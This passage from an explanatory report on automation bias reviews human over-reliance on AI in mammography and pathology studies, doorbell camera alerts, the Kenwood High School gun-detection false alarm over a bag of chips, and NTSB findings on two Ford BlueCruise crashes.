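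At least one experiment with pictures found hardly any over-reliance. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, showed 132 people distorted photographs of everyday things such as dogs, chairs and trucks. Each person worked with one of three classifiers, which were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. The screen showed the classifier's confidence in each possible label. All three classifiers improved people's accuracy, even the one that was less accurate than they were. The researchers tested for automation bias by comparing people's scores with what they would have scored by always accepting the classifier's answer. This test could miss people who relied on the classifier too much but didn't always agree with it. But participants also came close to the highest possible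 score, which counted a picture as correct if either the person or the classifier was right, and this leaves little room for relying on the classifier too much or too little. The researchers suggest three reasons: people are experts at recognising everyday objects, they had to state their confidence in each answer, and they learned the right answer after every picture. A doorbell owner who opens the picture has the first advantage, but a guard or a radiologist seldom learns the right answer straight away.

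### Radiologists and pathologists

Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead even very experienced radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%.

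These alarming results overstate the harm that wrong suggestions did, because the higher figures include the help that radiologists got from correct suggestions. The radiologists did not rate the mammograms without advice, so we can't tell how many they would have got right by themselves.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from the British national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with commercial software from Lunit, which marks suspicious areas and scores each one. The software's errors were real, but the researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that it failed to mark and 14 healthy cases where it marked something. The readers detected a median of 71% of those 14 cancers without the software and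 39% with it.

So the readers missed many cancers they had found six weeks earlier, apparently because the software had not marked them. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes during both rounds. On the unmarked cancers, their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the software and 0.47 without it. This change is small compared with the drop in detection, so the readers probably also interpreted what they saw differently.

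More surprisingly, readers did better with the software on the 14 healthy cases it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology news outlet AuntMinnie, describes one such case, in which the software marked three areas with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing in general to recall women for further tests, which would explain both the missed cancers and the extra healthy cases cleared. Correct marks can help. RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, describes a study in which 12 radiologists spent more time on areas that contained real lesions and detected cancer more accurately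 when they had AI support.

In the study by Taib and colleagues, the software's marks were available from the start. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan, that compared giving the AI's advice before and after a first reading. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings up or down by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating before deciding, they followed it in 36.1% of the altered cases. When they saw it only after a first reading, they abandoned a correct rating for the AI's wrong one in 33.9%. The first reading seems to have offered little protection, though six radiologists are too few to rule out a larger benefit.

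In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

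The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% cut-off, the share of tumour cells that a particular DNA test requires. In 560 estimates with AI, the experts moved to the AI's side of the cut-off 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. The paper's 7% rate of automation bias is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 estimates. Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because tumour percentages are hard to judge by eye, and an expert who estimates twice will sometimes land on different sides of the cut-off by chance. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

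An expert can also move towards the AI's number without crossing the cut-off. Researchers measure this with the *weight of advice*:

**Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

The weight a pathologist places on the AI's advice is 0 if she ignores it and 1 if she adopts it. If she first says 20%, the AI says 40% and she then settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the estimates and found a weight of 0.44 for the AI's estimate and 0.55 for the pathologist's own earlier one.

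They call this pull *anchoring*, the tendency of people to shift their judgement towards a number or opinion they have seen. But moving towards advice isn't necessarily a mistake. The average of two independent estimates is often better than either, and the experts' average error fell with AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The experts also moved towards the AI's number when it was a poor one, although they moved less, and this is better evidence of bias.

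### Why people accept wrong advice

Mosier and Skitka's explanation, that people are saving effort, has some support. The extra work in Beck's experiment made people object less often, and the readers in Taib's study searched unmarked cancers slightly less. But saving effort explains only part of what happens. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they changed a rating after seeing an AI's output. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. Someone who overrules her own judgement after looking has not saved the effort of looking. Jovchevski and colleagues would call that strong automation bias if the evidence contradicted the AI, and the effort explanation fits the weak form better.

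There is good evidence for anchoring if the term means only that people's answers move towards the advice. The evidence is weaker if anchoring means that people give extra weight to whatever they see first, because the radiologists in Milan followed late advice almost as often as early advice.

On the whole, people don't follow an AI more readily than a human who gives the same advice. This counts against another common explanation, that machines have a special authority. Roy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Pearson's participants gave answers that matched the guidance on an average of 48.4 faces when it supposedly came from an AI and 46.9 when it supposedly came from people, which is not a significant difference. Neither the cadets nor the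 young members of the public switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. In the full nine-country survey, which source people preferred depended on how much training it had supposedly had.

For tasks like these, automation bias may well therefore be just ordinary advice-taking. If so, researchers should look for its causes in how people treat advice generally. This would be consistent with the definition of automation bias, which doesn't require that people trust machines more than each other. A patient whose radiologist misses a cancer is harmed either way. A radiologist also doesn't usually have a human colleague commenting on every image, whereas software can do so all day and repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it.

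People's attitudes to AI may still matter. In Beck's experiment, people with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Pearson and colleagues found that, among people with AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Among people with human guidance, trust in other people made no such difference. Kahn and colleagues, however, found no clear relationship between attitudes to AI and following its wrong advice. None of these researchers could assign attitudes at random, so people sceptical of AI may just be more careful in general.

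A record of good performance probably makes people less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. People should rely more on a better system, but they then get little practice at noticing the errors that remain. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser's warning that even experienced colleagues who are used to good results might overlook a change in performance after a software update. It's less clear how much experience people need before a system's record affects how they treat its suggestions. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven, though three may have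 been too few. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten right suggestions, but they had no group that began with wrong ones, so their study can't show how much the good start contributed.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. The pathology experts made 19 harmful changes in 280 estimates with the ten-second limit and 19 in 280 without it, but their average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. They also relied on the AI more overall when time was short. Thirty-eight cases are too few for much confidence in either comparison. Horowitz and Kahn found slightly more switching in their harder rounds, but these also hid more of the plane, which is a good reason to accept help. A countdown also differs from the pressure in a real laboratory, where someone must finish a pile of cases by the end of the day but can decide how long to spend on each.

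Low self-confidence seems to have a small effect on how much people rely on AI. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were about one percentage point less likely to switch their answer after AI advice for each extra plane they had identified correctly in practice. Pathologists who felt surer of their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt surer of their estimates *with* AI relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with the AI made them more confident. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found that participants who were unsure about a picture still did much better than they would have by accepting the classifier's answer, because the classifier was often wrong on those pictures too.

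### What expertise protects against

Experienced people are usually better at rejecting a wrong suggestion. After wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones. In Milan, when radiologists saw a wrong rating before deciding, the least experienced followed it 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers and 20 brain scans, found a larger difference. In some scans, the AI had wrongly marked harmless features as aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time both with and without AI. Each of these figures comes from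 only 30 readings, but the pattern matches the mammography studies.

An expert can probably reject a wrong mark more easily because it shows her exactly where to look. She can examine the supposed aneurysm, recognise a normal branching of the vessel, and dismiss the mark. This depends on knowledge of the particular task rather than general intelligence or care. Beck's annotators were good at spotting swapped digits but mostly missed a figure that broke an accounting rule they did not understand.

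Expertise offers less protection when the system misses something. The ten breast screening readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and their detection of unmarked cancers still fell by 32 percentage points. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In that study, the software raised the share of cancers detected by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. The best readers may simply have had the most to lose, since they were finding cancers that the software missed. When the software marks nothing, an expert has no specific claim to check and has to search the whole image as thoroughly as she would without it. That may be hard to keep up if she usually finds nothing.

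### Artificial tasks and frequent errors

None of these experiments measured people at their ordinary work, and nobody was harmed by a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the radiologists in Dratsch's study were responding to what they believed was AI advice, not to a real product. Taib's readers used real software, but they had little experience of it, and 40 of the 60 mammograms showed cancer, a far higher proportion than in ordinary screening. People might take more care with real patients, or they might take less after months of routine. We can't tell which from these experiments, so it would be a mistake to treat their percentages as estimates of what happens in a hospital.

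The systems were also wrong much more often than most products would be. Their advice was wrong 30% of the time in the studies by Dratsch and Pesapane and about half the time in the experiments with planes and faces. Researchers have a practical reason to use such error-prone systems, since an expert might have to read thousands of pictures before a highly accurate one made enough mistakes to study. But frequent errors increase the total number of mistakes that people make, which exaggerates the harm. They also give people a chance to notice that the system is unreliable and become suspicious, as von Felten's participants seem to have done, which may make each wrong output less persuasive than it would be in practice.

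Suppose a system in an experiment is wrong in 30 cases out of 100 and people follow it in 36% of those. They make about 11 mistakes because of it. Now suppose a product on the market is wrong in only two cases out of 100, but people have come to trust it so much that they follow it in three-quarters of those. They make between one and two mistakes. These figures are invented, but they show how people could become much worse at catching a system's errors while making far fewer mistakes overall. A hospital that tracked only the total number of mistakes would see an improvement and might not notice that its staff were catching a much smaller share of the system's errors.

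## Camera alerts: packages at the door and suspected guns at school

Camera alerts affect people differently from advice about a picture already in front of them, because people also take the absence of an alert as a reason not to look. The owner of a doorbell camera may check her front step when her phone buzzes, and otherwise she gets on with her work. Radiologists who use AI, by contrast, still look at every mammogram, whether or not the software has marked anything.

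### Compliance and reliance

Alarm researchers have separate names for these two responses. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler call the tendency to act on an alert *compliance*, and the tendency to do nothing while there is no alert *reliance*. (The usual sense of reliance covers both.) An owner who goes to the door after a parcel alert is complying, and if she leaves it shut all afternoon because her phone is quiet, she is relying on the camera. Both terms describe only behaviour. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* argues that this makes them more useful than terms such as trust or complacency, because a researcher can observe behaviour without guessing what the person was thinking.

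Ideally, the owner's compliance would depend on how often alerts are right, and her reliance on how often silence is right. In the invented doorbell example, silence was right more often than alerts were, and lowering the threshold would widen this gap.

People don't separate the two responses so neatly. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that an aid's misses affected only reliance, whereas its false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. The drop in reliance is odd, because an alarm that often goes off for nothing is probably sensitive enough to catch most real events, so its silence should be reassuring. People seem to decide instead that the alarm is bad in general, which in Lee and See's terms means their trust lacks specificity.

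Researchers can observe reliance by tracking where people look. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had four groups fly simulated drones while searching the ground and monitoring the aircraft's systems. One group monitored the systems without help, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were only 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The results were consistent with the distinction between reliance and compliance. People with a miss-prone aid should rely on it less and keep checking the instruments themselves, while people whose aid gives many false alerts should comply less and respond to it more slowly.

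### The cry wolf effect

False alarms are common partly because designers set thresholds very low in order to miss as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as a "fail-safe approach". Most of the resulting alarms are false, and operators who experience this often come to trust the system less, respond more slowly and sometimes stop responding, which researchers call the *cry wolf* phenomenon. The problem is severe in hospitals. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which between 80% and 99% of alarms were false or clinically insignificant, and says that staff silence, disable or ignore them. A nurse who ignores an alarm that is nearly always wrong is usually right to do so, but a patient may suffer when the alarm is real.

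The number of false alarms does not reliably predict how people will respond. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports two experiments on spotting road hazards. The first included hazards without a warning. The second also included warnings without a hazard, and participants ignored the warnings whether the system's overall reliability was high or low. But the paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates. In one study, false alarms even helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed something critical. People probably also consider how much effort a response takes and what might happen if they ignore a real alarm. If so, the same false alarm rate could have very different effects at a front door and at a school.

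### Parcels and written descriptions

A doorbell camera sends a package alert only if it detects something, starts recording and labels the object a package, and if the owner's settings allow the alert. Google lets Nest owners limit alerts to certain parts of the picture or to times when nobody is home, and notifications in its Home app are off until the owner turns them on. If no alert arrives, there may be no package, but the software may also have missed one, the courier may have left it outside the chosen zone, or the owner may have forgotten a setting. Owners cannot turn off the alert that a camera has gone offline, so an offline camera won't be mistaken for a lack of packages.

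Google acknowledges that its cameras can have trouble in the dark, mistake pictures for real things, and misidentify close relatives. Families can usually sort out mix-ups between relatives. But if money goes missing and the camera identifies the afternoon's only visitor as one brother when it was the other, a parent who treats that identification as fact could accuse the wrong son.

Camera makers have recently begun to replace short labels with written descriptions. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* explains that a notification may first read "Person seen" and later change to "Person rides bike outside". Subscribers to its most expensive plan also get an evening summary of the day, called Home Brief, and can search their recordings by typing a question. Google tells them they don't need to tap every recorded event to find out what happened.

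This is convenient, but it gives owners less reason to check. A plain motion alert gives so little information that anyone who cares has to open the video, while "Person leaving package on porch" seems to make that unnecessary. A daily summary has to leave some events out, and an owner who reads only the summary can't tell which. The descriptions can include screams or breaking glass, but only when the camera has already started recording because of movement or because it has detected a person, animal, package or vehicle. An owner who knows that descriptions can include screams might wrongly assume that if none is mentioned, nobody screamed.

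A report in the Greek newspaper To Vima collects mistakes that American owners have noticed in their cameras' alerts. Kristi Buckley was at work in Houston when her Wyze camera reported that her neighbour's house was on fire. She hurried into a hallway and played the video, which showed the red brake lights of the neighbour's car. A Ring camera on Long Island reported a bear, and its owner, Tauf Chowdhury, worried that it might be a person, but it was a raccoon. In Florida, Vanessa Soderstrom's Blink camera reported someone at the sliding glass door, and she thought of a burglar until she realised that the camera had seen her niece's reflection. Another owner tested his camera by wearing a horror clown mask on his porch. The alert correctly said that a person was standing there and looking around, but it didn't mention the mask.

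Wyze says its descriptive alerts, introduced in early 2025, are usually accurate and improving. Ring says its descriptions may occasionally be imprecise. Both statements are plausible, and Buckley says she loves her camera, which can distinguish a blue jay from other birds. But a handful of stories isn't enough to estimate an error rate, especially when people tell them because they are funny.

Stories like these are also a poor guide to how often owners act without checking. Buckley and Chowdhury learned of the mistakes because they found out what the camera had really filmed. An owner who comes home to an empty step without having opened the video may well blame a thief and never learn that the camera was wrong. Her mistake would not make the newspapers, and it would show up in the maker's feedback only if she went back and marked the description as wrong.

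The harm in such cases is usually modest. A missed alert may leave a parcel on the step, where somebody steals it. A false one may cause a wasted trip home, an unfair accusation against a neighbour or courier, or a needless call to the police. Buckley's alert could have led to a fire engine being sent to a parked car, but she checked first, which took less than a minute. If the fire had been real, that delay would have mattered little compared with the time the fire brigade needs to arrive.

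### Kenwood High School

Gun detection software uses much the same technology. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes a system sold by Omnilert, a Virginia company, that searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that resemble firearms. If a possible gun scores above a threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff review the images and decide whether to forward them to school officials, who then decide whether to involve the police. Omnilert advertises that its staff can verify an alert in as little as three seconds.

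Baltimore County, Maryland, brought in the system in 2023 and had it in all its schools by spring 2024. The district's safety department was supposed to review each alert and either validate it and notify the police, or cancel it, which would end the response. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says other administrators also received alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

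On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert issued an alert. According to the students' later lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that there was a gun. Omnilert's staff had looked at the picture and forwarded it. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the state's Office of the Inspector General for Education later found that fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police.

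By 7:06, two district safety officials and a police representative had reviewed the images and cancelled the alert. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, which draws on the lawsuit, says they recognised a bag of crisps and that the system automatically sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert.

The school's principal, Kate Smith, did not notice the cancellation. According to the inspector general, she opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone screen could cause someone to overlook the cancellation text. She also tried to reach the safety staff. At 7:17, eleven minutes after the officials cancelled the alert, she contacted the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, he called the local precinct.

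The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The lawsuit, which Simpson (2026) summarises in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, describes at least six police cars and eight officers, several with their guns drawn. The officers ordered the four boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. The principal learned of the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the grounds.

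Doubt seems to have disappeared as the report passed from one person to the next. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, says the principal told the resource officer in a message that the object might not be a weapon. Six minutes later, the police arrived in response to a person with a weapon. The lawsuit says the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before they drew their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

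The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that, according to the lawsuit, one officer told the students "AI is not the best" and another swore about "Omnilerts". The officers may have doubted the software all along, but they could hardly ignore a report of a gun at a school. If so, they relied on its output without trusting it much, as the Canadian judges and lawyers did with their risk-assessment software.

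### How often the alerts needed police

The Kenwood alert was one of thousands. The inspector general found that the software searched images from 9,500 cameras (the district says over 7,000) and that fewer than 1% of the alerts sent to staff required a call to the police. Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of what the software flagged. If both percentages cover the same period, fewer than 4 in 10,000 of the software's detections led to an alert that required a call to the police.

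The lawsuit goes too far, as Matthews points out, in treating the inspector general's finding as proof that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, because some alerts involved replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. A realistic toy gun may not require the police, but staff would probably want to know about it. The 1% is therefore not quite a positive predictive value, but it does show how little a 90% score meant in that setting, since very few of the alerts that reached the district required the police.

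The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the county has 12 false positives a day. If he is right, each camera produces one about every two years, which is a low rate for software that runs all day. But the county has 165 schools, so an average school would have a false alarm about every two weeks. The principal at Kenwood responded to an alert she should have left alone, presumably because ignoring a real gun would be so much worse, although one might expect principals to start ignoring alerts when false alarms are that frequent.

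The cry wolf effect may be a greater danger for the safety officials who judge alerts from the whole county. Almost every alert they see is harmless, and they have to decide quickly. They were right to cancel the Doritos alert, but after thousands like it, they might cancel one that shows a real gun.

### Did the system work as intended?

Omnilert and the district said at first that the system had worked. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* quotes the company's statement that the system "operated as designed" by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to alert humans so that they could look.

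This defence has some merit. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, so its software sends anything that could be a firearm for review. This fail-safe approach makes sense as long as a person looks at the picture before anyone acts. The people responsible did look, and they reached the right answer within two minutes. The software could not have prevented a principal from passing on a picture.

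But the defence covers only the detector and the first two minutes. The district's list of recipients, text messages and instructions to staff also contributed to the outcome. Fifteen people got the alert before the safety officials had decided whether it was real. A principal who reads that one of her students may have a gun will naturally want to act, so it was unwise to send her that message and expect her to treat it as background information. The cancellation also came in a form she could easily miss while she looked closely at the image, as a careful person would.

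Staff also seem to have lacked a clear, shared understanding of the procedure. The Banner reported that the district's spokesperson initially said Smith had followed protocol, then clarified three days after the incident that administrators should deal directly with central security staff. Officials told the inspector general that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but the inspector general could not confirm this because nobody produced attendance logs.

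Even Omnilert's own review is open to question. The company's spokesman said the object looked like a gun to most people even when they knew it was not one. Allen said the image police showed him looked like a bag of chips. The company has not released the picture, so outsiders cannot judge. The district's officials apparently recognised the bag quickly, which suggests that Omnilert's staff could have done so too if they had taken longer. But the staff may have been following a sensible instruction to forward anything doubtful.

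The inspector general found that the software showed no bias, since it responds to objects and movement and does not consider race or gender. This finding doesn't show whether the software makes mistakes equally often for everyone, which would require comparing error rates. It also doesn't cover the people who handled the alert. All four students are Black, and Allen's grandfather questioned whether the principal would have called for help if they had been white.

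Charles County, also in Maryland, installed Omnilert in the same year but sends its alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs the team, told The Banner that principals are not security experts. His staff review each alert before they contact the principal. They can then send the principal a picture, ask who the student is and call the parents if the object turns out to be a toy. Stoddard says his district has had no false positives. He may mean that none led to a police response, since software that flags toy weapons would surely also flag some harmless objects. His district is also much smaller than Baltimore County, which makes it easier for one team to review every alert. But if Baltimore County had used his procedure, the Kenwood alert would probably have ended at 7:06.

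The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, holding training twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators and police partners in November 2025. That month, police searched Parkville High School, also in the district, after another false Omnilert alert, and staff moved students out of the way during the search, according to CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. A year later, after the four students sued, the district said it was still using Omnilert in all its schools. Omnilert apologised to the students and said a cancelled alert must stay cancelled.

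### When the detector is silent

On January 22, 2025, nine months before the Kenwood incident, a 17-year-old fired ten shots in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old student and then himself. Omnilert's software was running at the school but did not detect the gun. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports the company's explanation that nobody brandished the weapon in view of a camera with gun detection switched on. The school had no metal detectors. A student injured in the attack has since sued Omnilert, alleging that it did not adequately explain how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system.

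When such a system raises no alert, it means only that the system has not recognised a visible gun on the cameras it monitors. It would not detect a gun inside a backpack. Guns at school are so rare that a system that never raised an alert would be correct almost every day, so a school could rely on its detector for years without learning whether it works. It would be a serious mistake to give up other precautions because of that record, and Omnilert describes its own product as one layer of a safety plan.

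Human reviewers don't always catch a false alarm before a school reacts. ZeroEyes, another vendor, also has analysts check each detection before it notifies anyone. But a Florida middle school locked down after the software identified a student's clarinet as a gun and the analysts apparently failed to correct the error (Jacobs, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*).

These systems can find real weapons. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district where one identified six real firearms. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but that figure includes fakes. However, Undark reports that there is little or no empirical evidence that AI detection has prevented a shooting in a real school. Since school shootings are rare, such evidence would be hard to collect even if the systems worked well.

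### The same mistake at a door and at a school

The software at Kenwood mistook a bag of chips for a gun, much as a doorbell camera might mistake a shopping bag for a parcel. Both alerts go to a phone, with a picture or video that the recipient can open.

The parcel alert, however, goes to the person who will be most affected if it is wrong. She can decide how carefully to check it, and she will soon see whether a parcel is on the step. At Kenwood, the alert went to people other than those who were handcuffed. Allen could not see it, did not know that anyone had cancelled it, and had no chance to explain before the police arrived. The report also passed through several people, each of whom could assume that someone earlier had checked it. The officers were armed and expected a gun, so a sudden movement could have been fatal. According to the lawsuit, one of them thanked the students for not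 running away, because that "would have been a real problem".

With parcels, a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low matters little. At a school, a higher threshold may miss a gun and a lower one will put more students at risk of an armed response, so what people do between the alert and the response matters much more. An alert that is probably wrong is still a good reason to look at the picture, but sending armed officers to confront a teenager requires much stronger evidence, and at Kenwood the people who looked had already found no gun.

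## Navigation: drivers who supervise a car's vision and blind people who rely on AI descriptions

The police officers at Kenwood High School could have looked at the picture before they drew their guns. A driver who uses partial automation may have only a few seconds to notice her car's mistake, and she has to be watching the road when it happens. Blind people who use a phone app to read a label or describe a street may have plenty of time and want to check the answer, but they can't do it by sight.

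### Why supervision decays

A car with partial automation steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, while the driver watches for hazards and failures and takes over when necessary. This is Level 2 on the scale published by the standards body SAE International. Level 2 includes systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel and, despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving.

The driver is in effect a human reviewer, but she often has no output to review. If the software fails to recognise a stopped lorry, the car keeps going as it would on a clear road, without showing her a wrong label that she could reject. The only sign of the miss is the lorry itself, so she will make an omission error unless she is already looking at the road.

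When a car's automation rarely fails, drivers find it hard to keep watching the road because their experience misleadingly suggests that looking away is safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets a situation it can't handle once every 10,000 miles, and its owner drives 1,000 miles a month with the automation on. She will face a failure about every ten months. If she looks away 30% of the time, she will go nearly three years on average before a failure happens while her eyes are off the road. Until then, nothing bad happens when she glances at her phone, so she has little reason to think the habit is dangerous. A system ten times as reliable would make her safer if she behaved the same way, but she would go more than eight years between failures, which would give her even less reason to watch the road.

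Drivers who steer by hand can't have such long lapses of attention, because the car soon drifts out of its lane. Automation takes over the steering, which kept their eyes on the road, but they must still watch the road. This division of work is close to what Parasuraman and Riley called the abuse of automation.

Carmakers try to compensate with driver monitoring, which uses sensors in the steering wheel or a camera pointed at the driver's face. The camera version is itself a recognition system that labels the driver as attentive or distracted, and it produces false alarms and misses like any other.

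### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), shows in detail how both the car's vision and the driver monitoring can fail. The NTSB investigates accidents in the United States and can recommend changes but not impose them. Both crashes in the report involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways at up to 80 mph.

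Above 65 mph, the car's cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles, which its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that signs, overpasses and bridge supports can look like stopped vehicles, and that braking suddenly for nothing affects surrounding traffic. A separate emergency braking system can respond to stopped vehicles at higher speeds, but only when the camera and radar together give it high confidence. Ford did not expect this generation of technology to reach that confidence when the car approaches a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

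This is a choice of threshold, and Ford had a serious reason for it, since a false alarm on a highway can cause a crash too. But it leaves the driver to catch what the system misses, and the owner's manual did not specifically say that the cruise control would ignore stopped vehicles above 65 mph. An owner who has felt the car slow behind other traffic hundreds of times might well expect it to stop for a parked car. In Lee and See's terms, her trust would lack specificity, but Ford did little to help her make it more specific.

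On the night of February 24, 2024, one of these cars hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, and the Honda's driver died. The car was travelling at about 75 mph, and neither it nor its driver braked or steered away before the crash.

The Ford's monitoring camera was tracking the driver's eyes and was set to alert him if he looked away from the road for more than five continuous seconds, but the timer restarted whenever he looked ahead for at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, watching the road only 4% of the time.

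The driver in San Antonio was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, as the car covered about 550 feet, he looked at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring system had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, but it gave no alert in the last five seconds, when it classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may have believed this because he had kept looking up and the alerts had stopped.

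Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia. It hit a car that had stopped behind a broken-down Prius, apparently to help, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. Again, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered away. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using her phone. The NTSB found that the monitoring system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight, so she could have used the phone without getting an alert.

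The NTSB named over-reliance in the probable cause of both crashes. In San Antonio, it said the driver failed to respond because of distraction "stemming from overreliance on the vehicle's hands-free partial automation system". In Philadelphia, it blamed alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and distraction from over-reliance and misuse. It also listed contributing causes, including the speeding in Philadelphia and the San Antonio car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, which may be why he had stopped there.

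The evidence of over-reliance is stronger for the San Antonio crash. People look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too, but steering by hand at 75 mph while watching the road less than a tenth of the time would be very difficult, so the automation at least made that degree of inattention possible. In Philadelphia, alcohol and speed could have caused a similar crash without any automation. In both cases, the driver of a car ahead saw the stopped vehicles in time to swerve around them, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers. This supports the NTSB's finding that the Ford drivers had an adequate opportunity to see the danger.

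The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring add up short distractions over a longer period, detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it, and time its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. It also wanted Ford to stop drivers from using BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, and to limit speeding. Its other recommendations included mandatory data recording and better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), would decide whether to adopt them.

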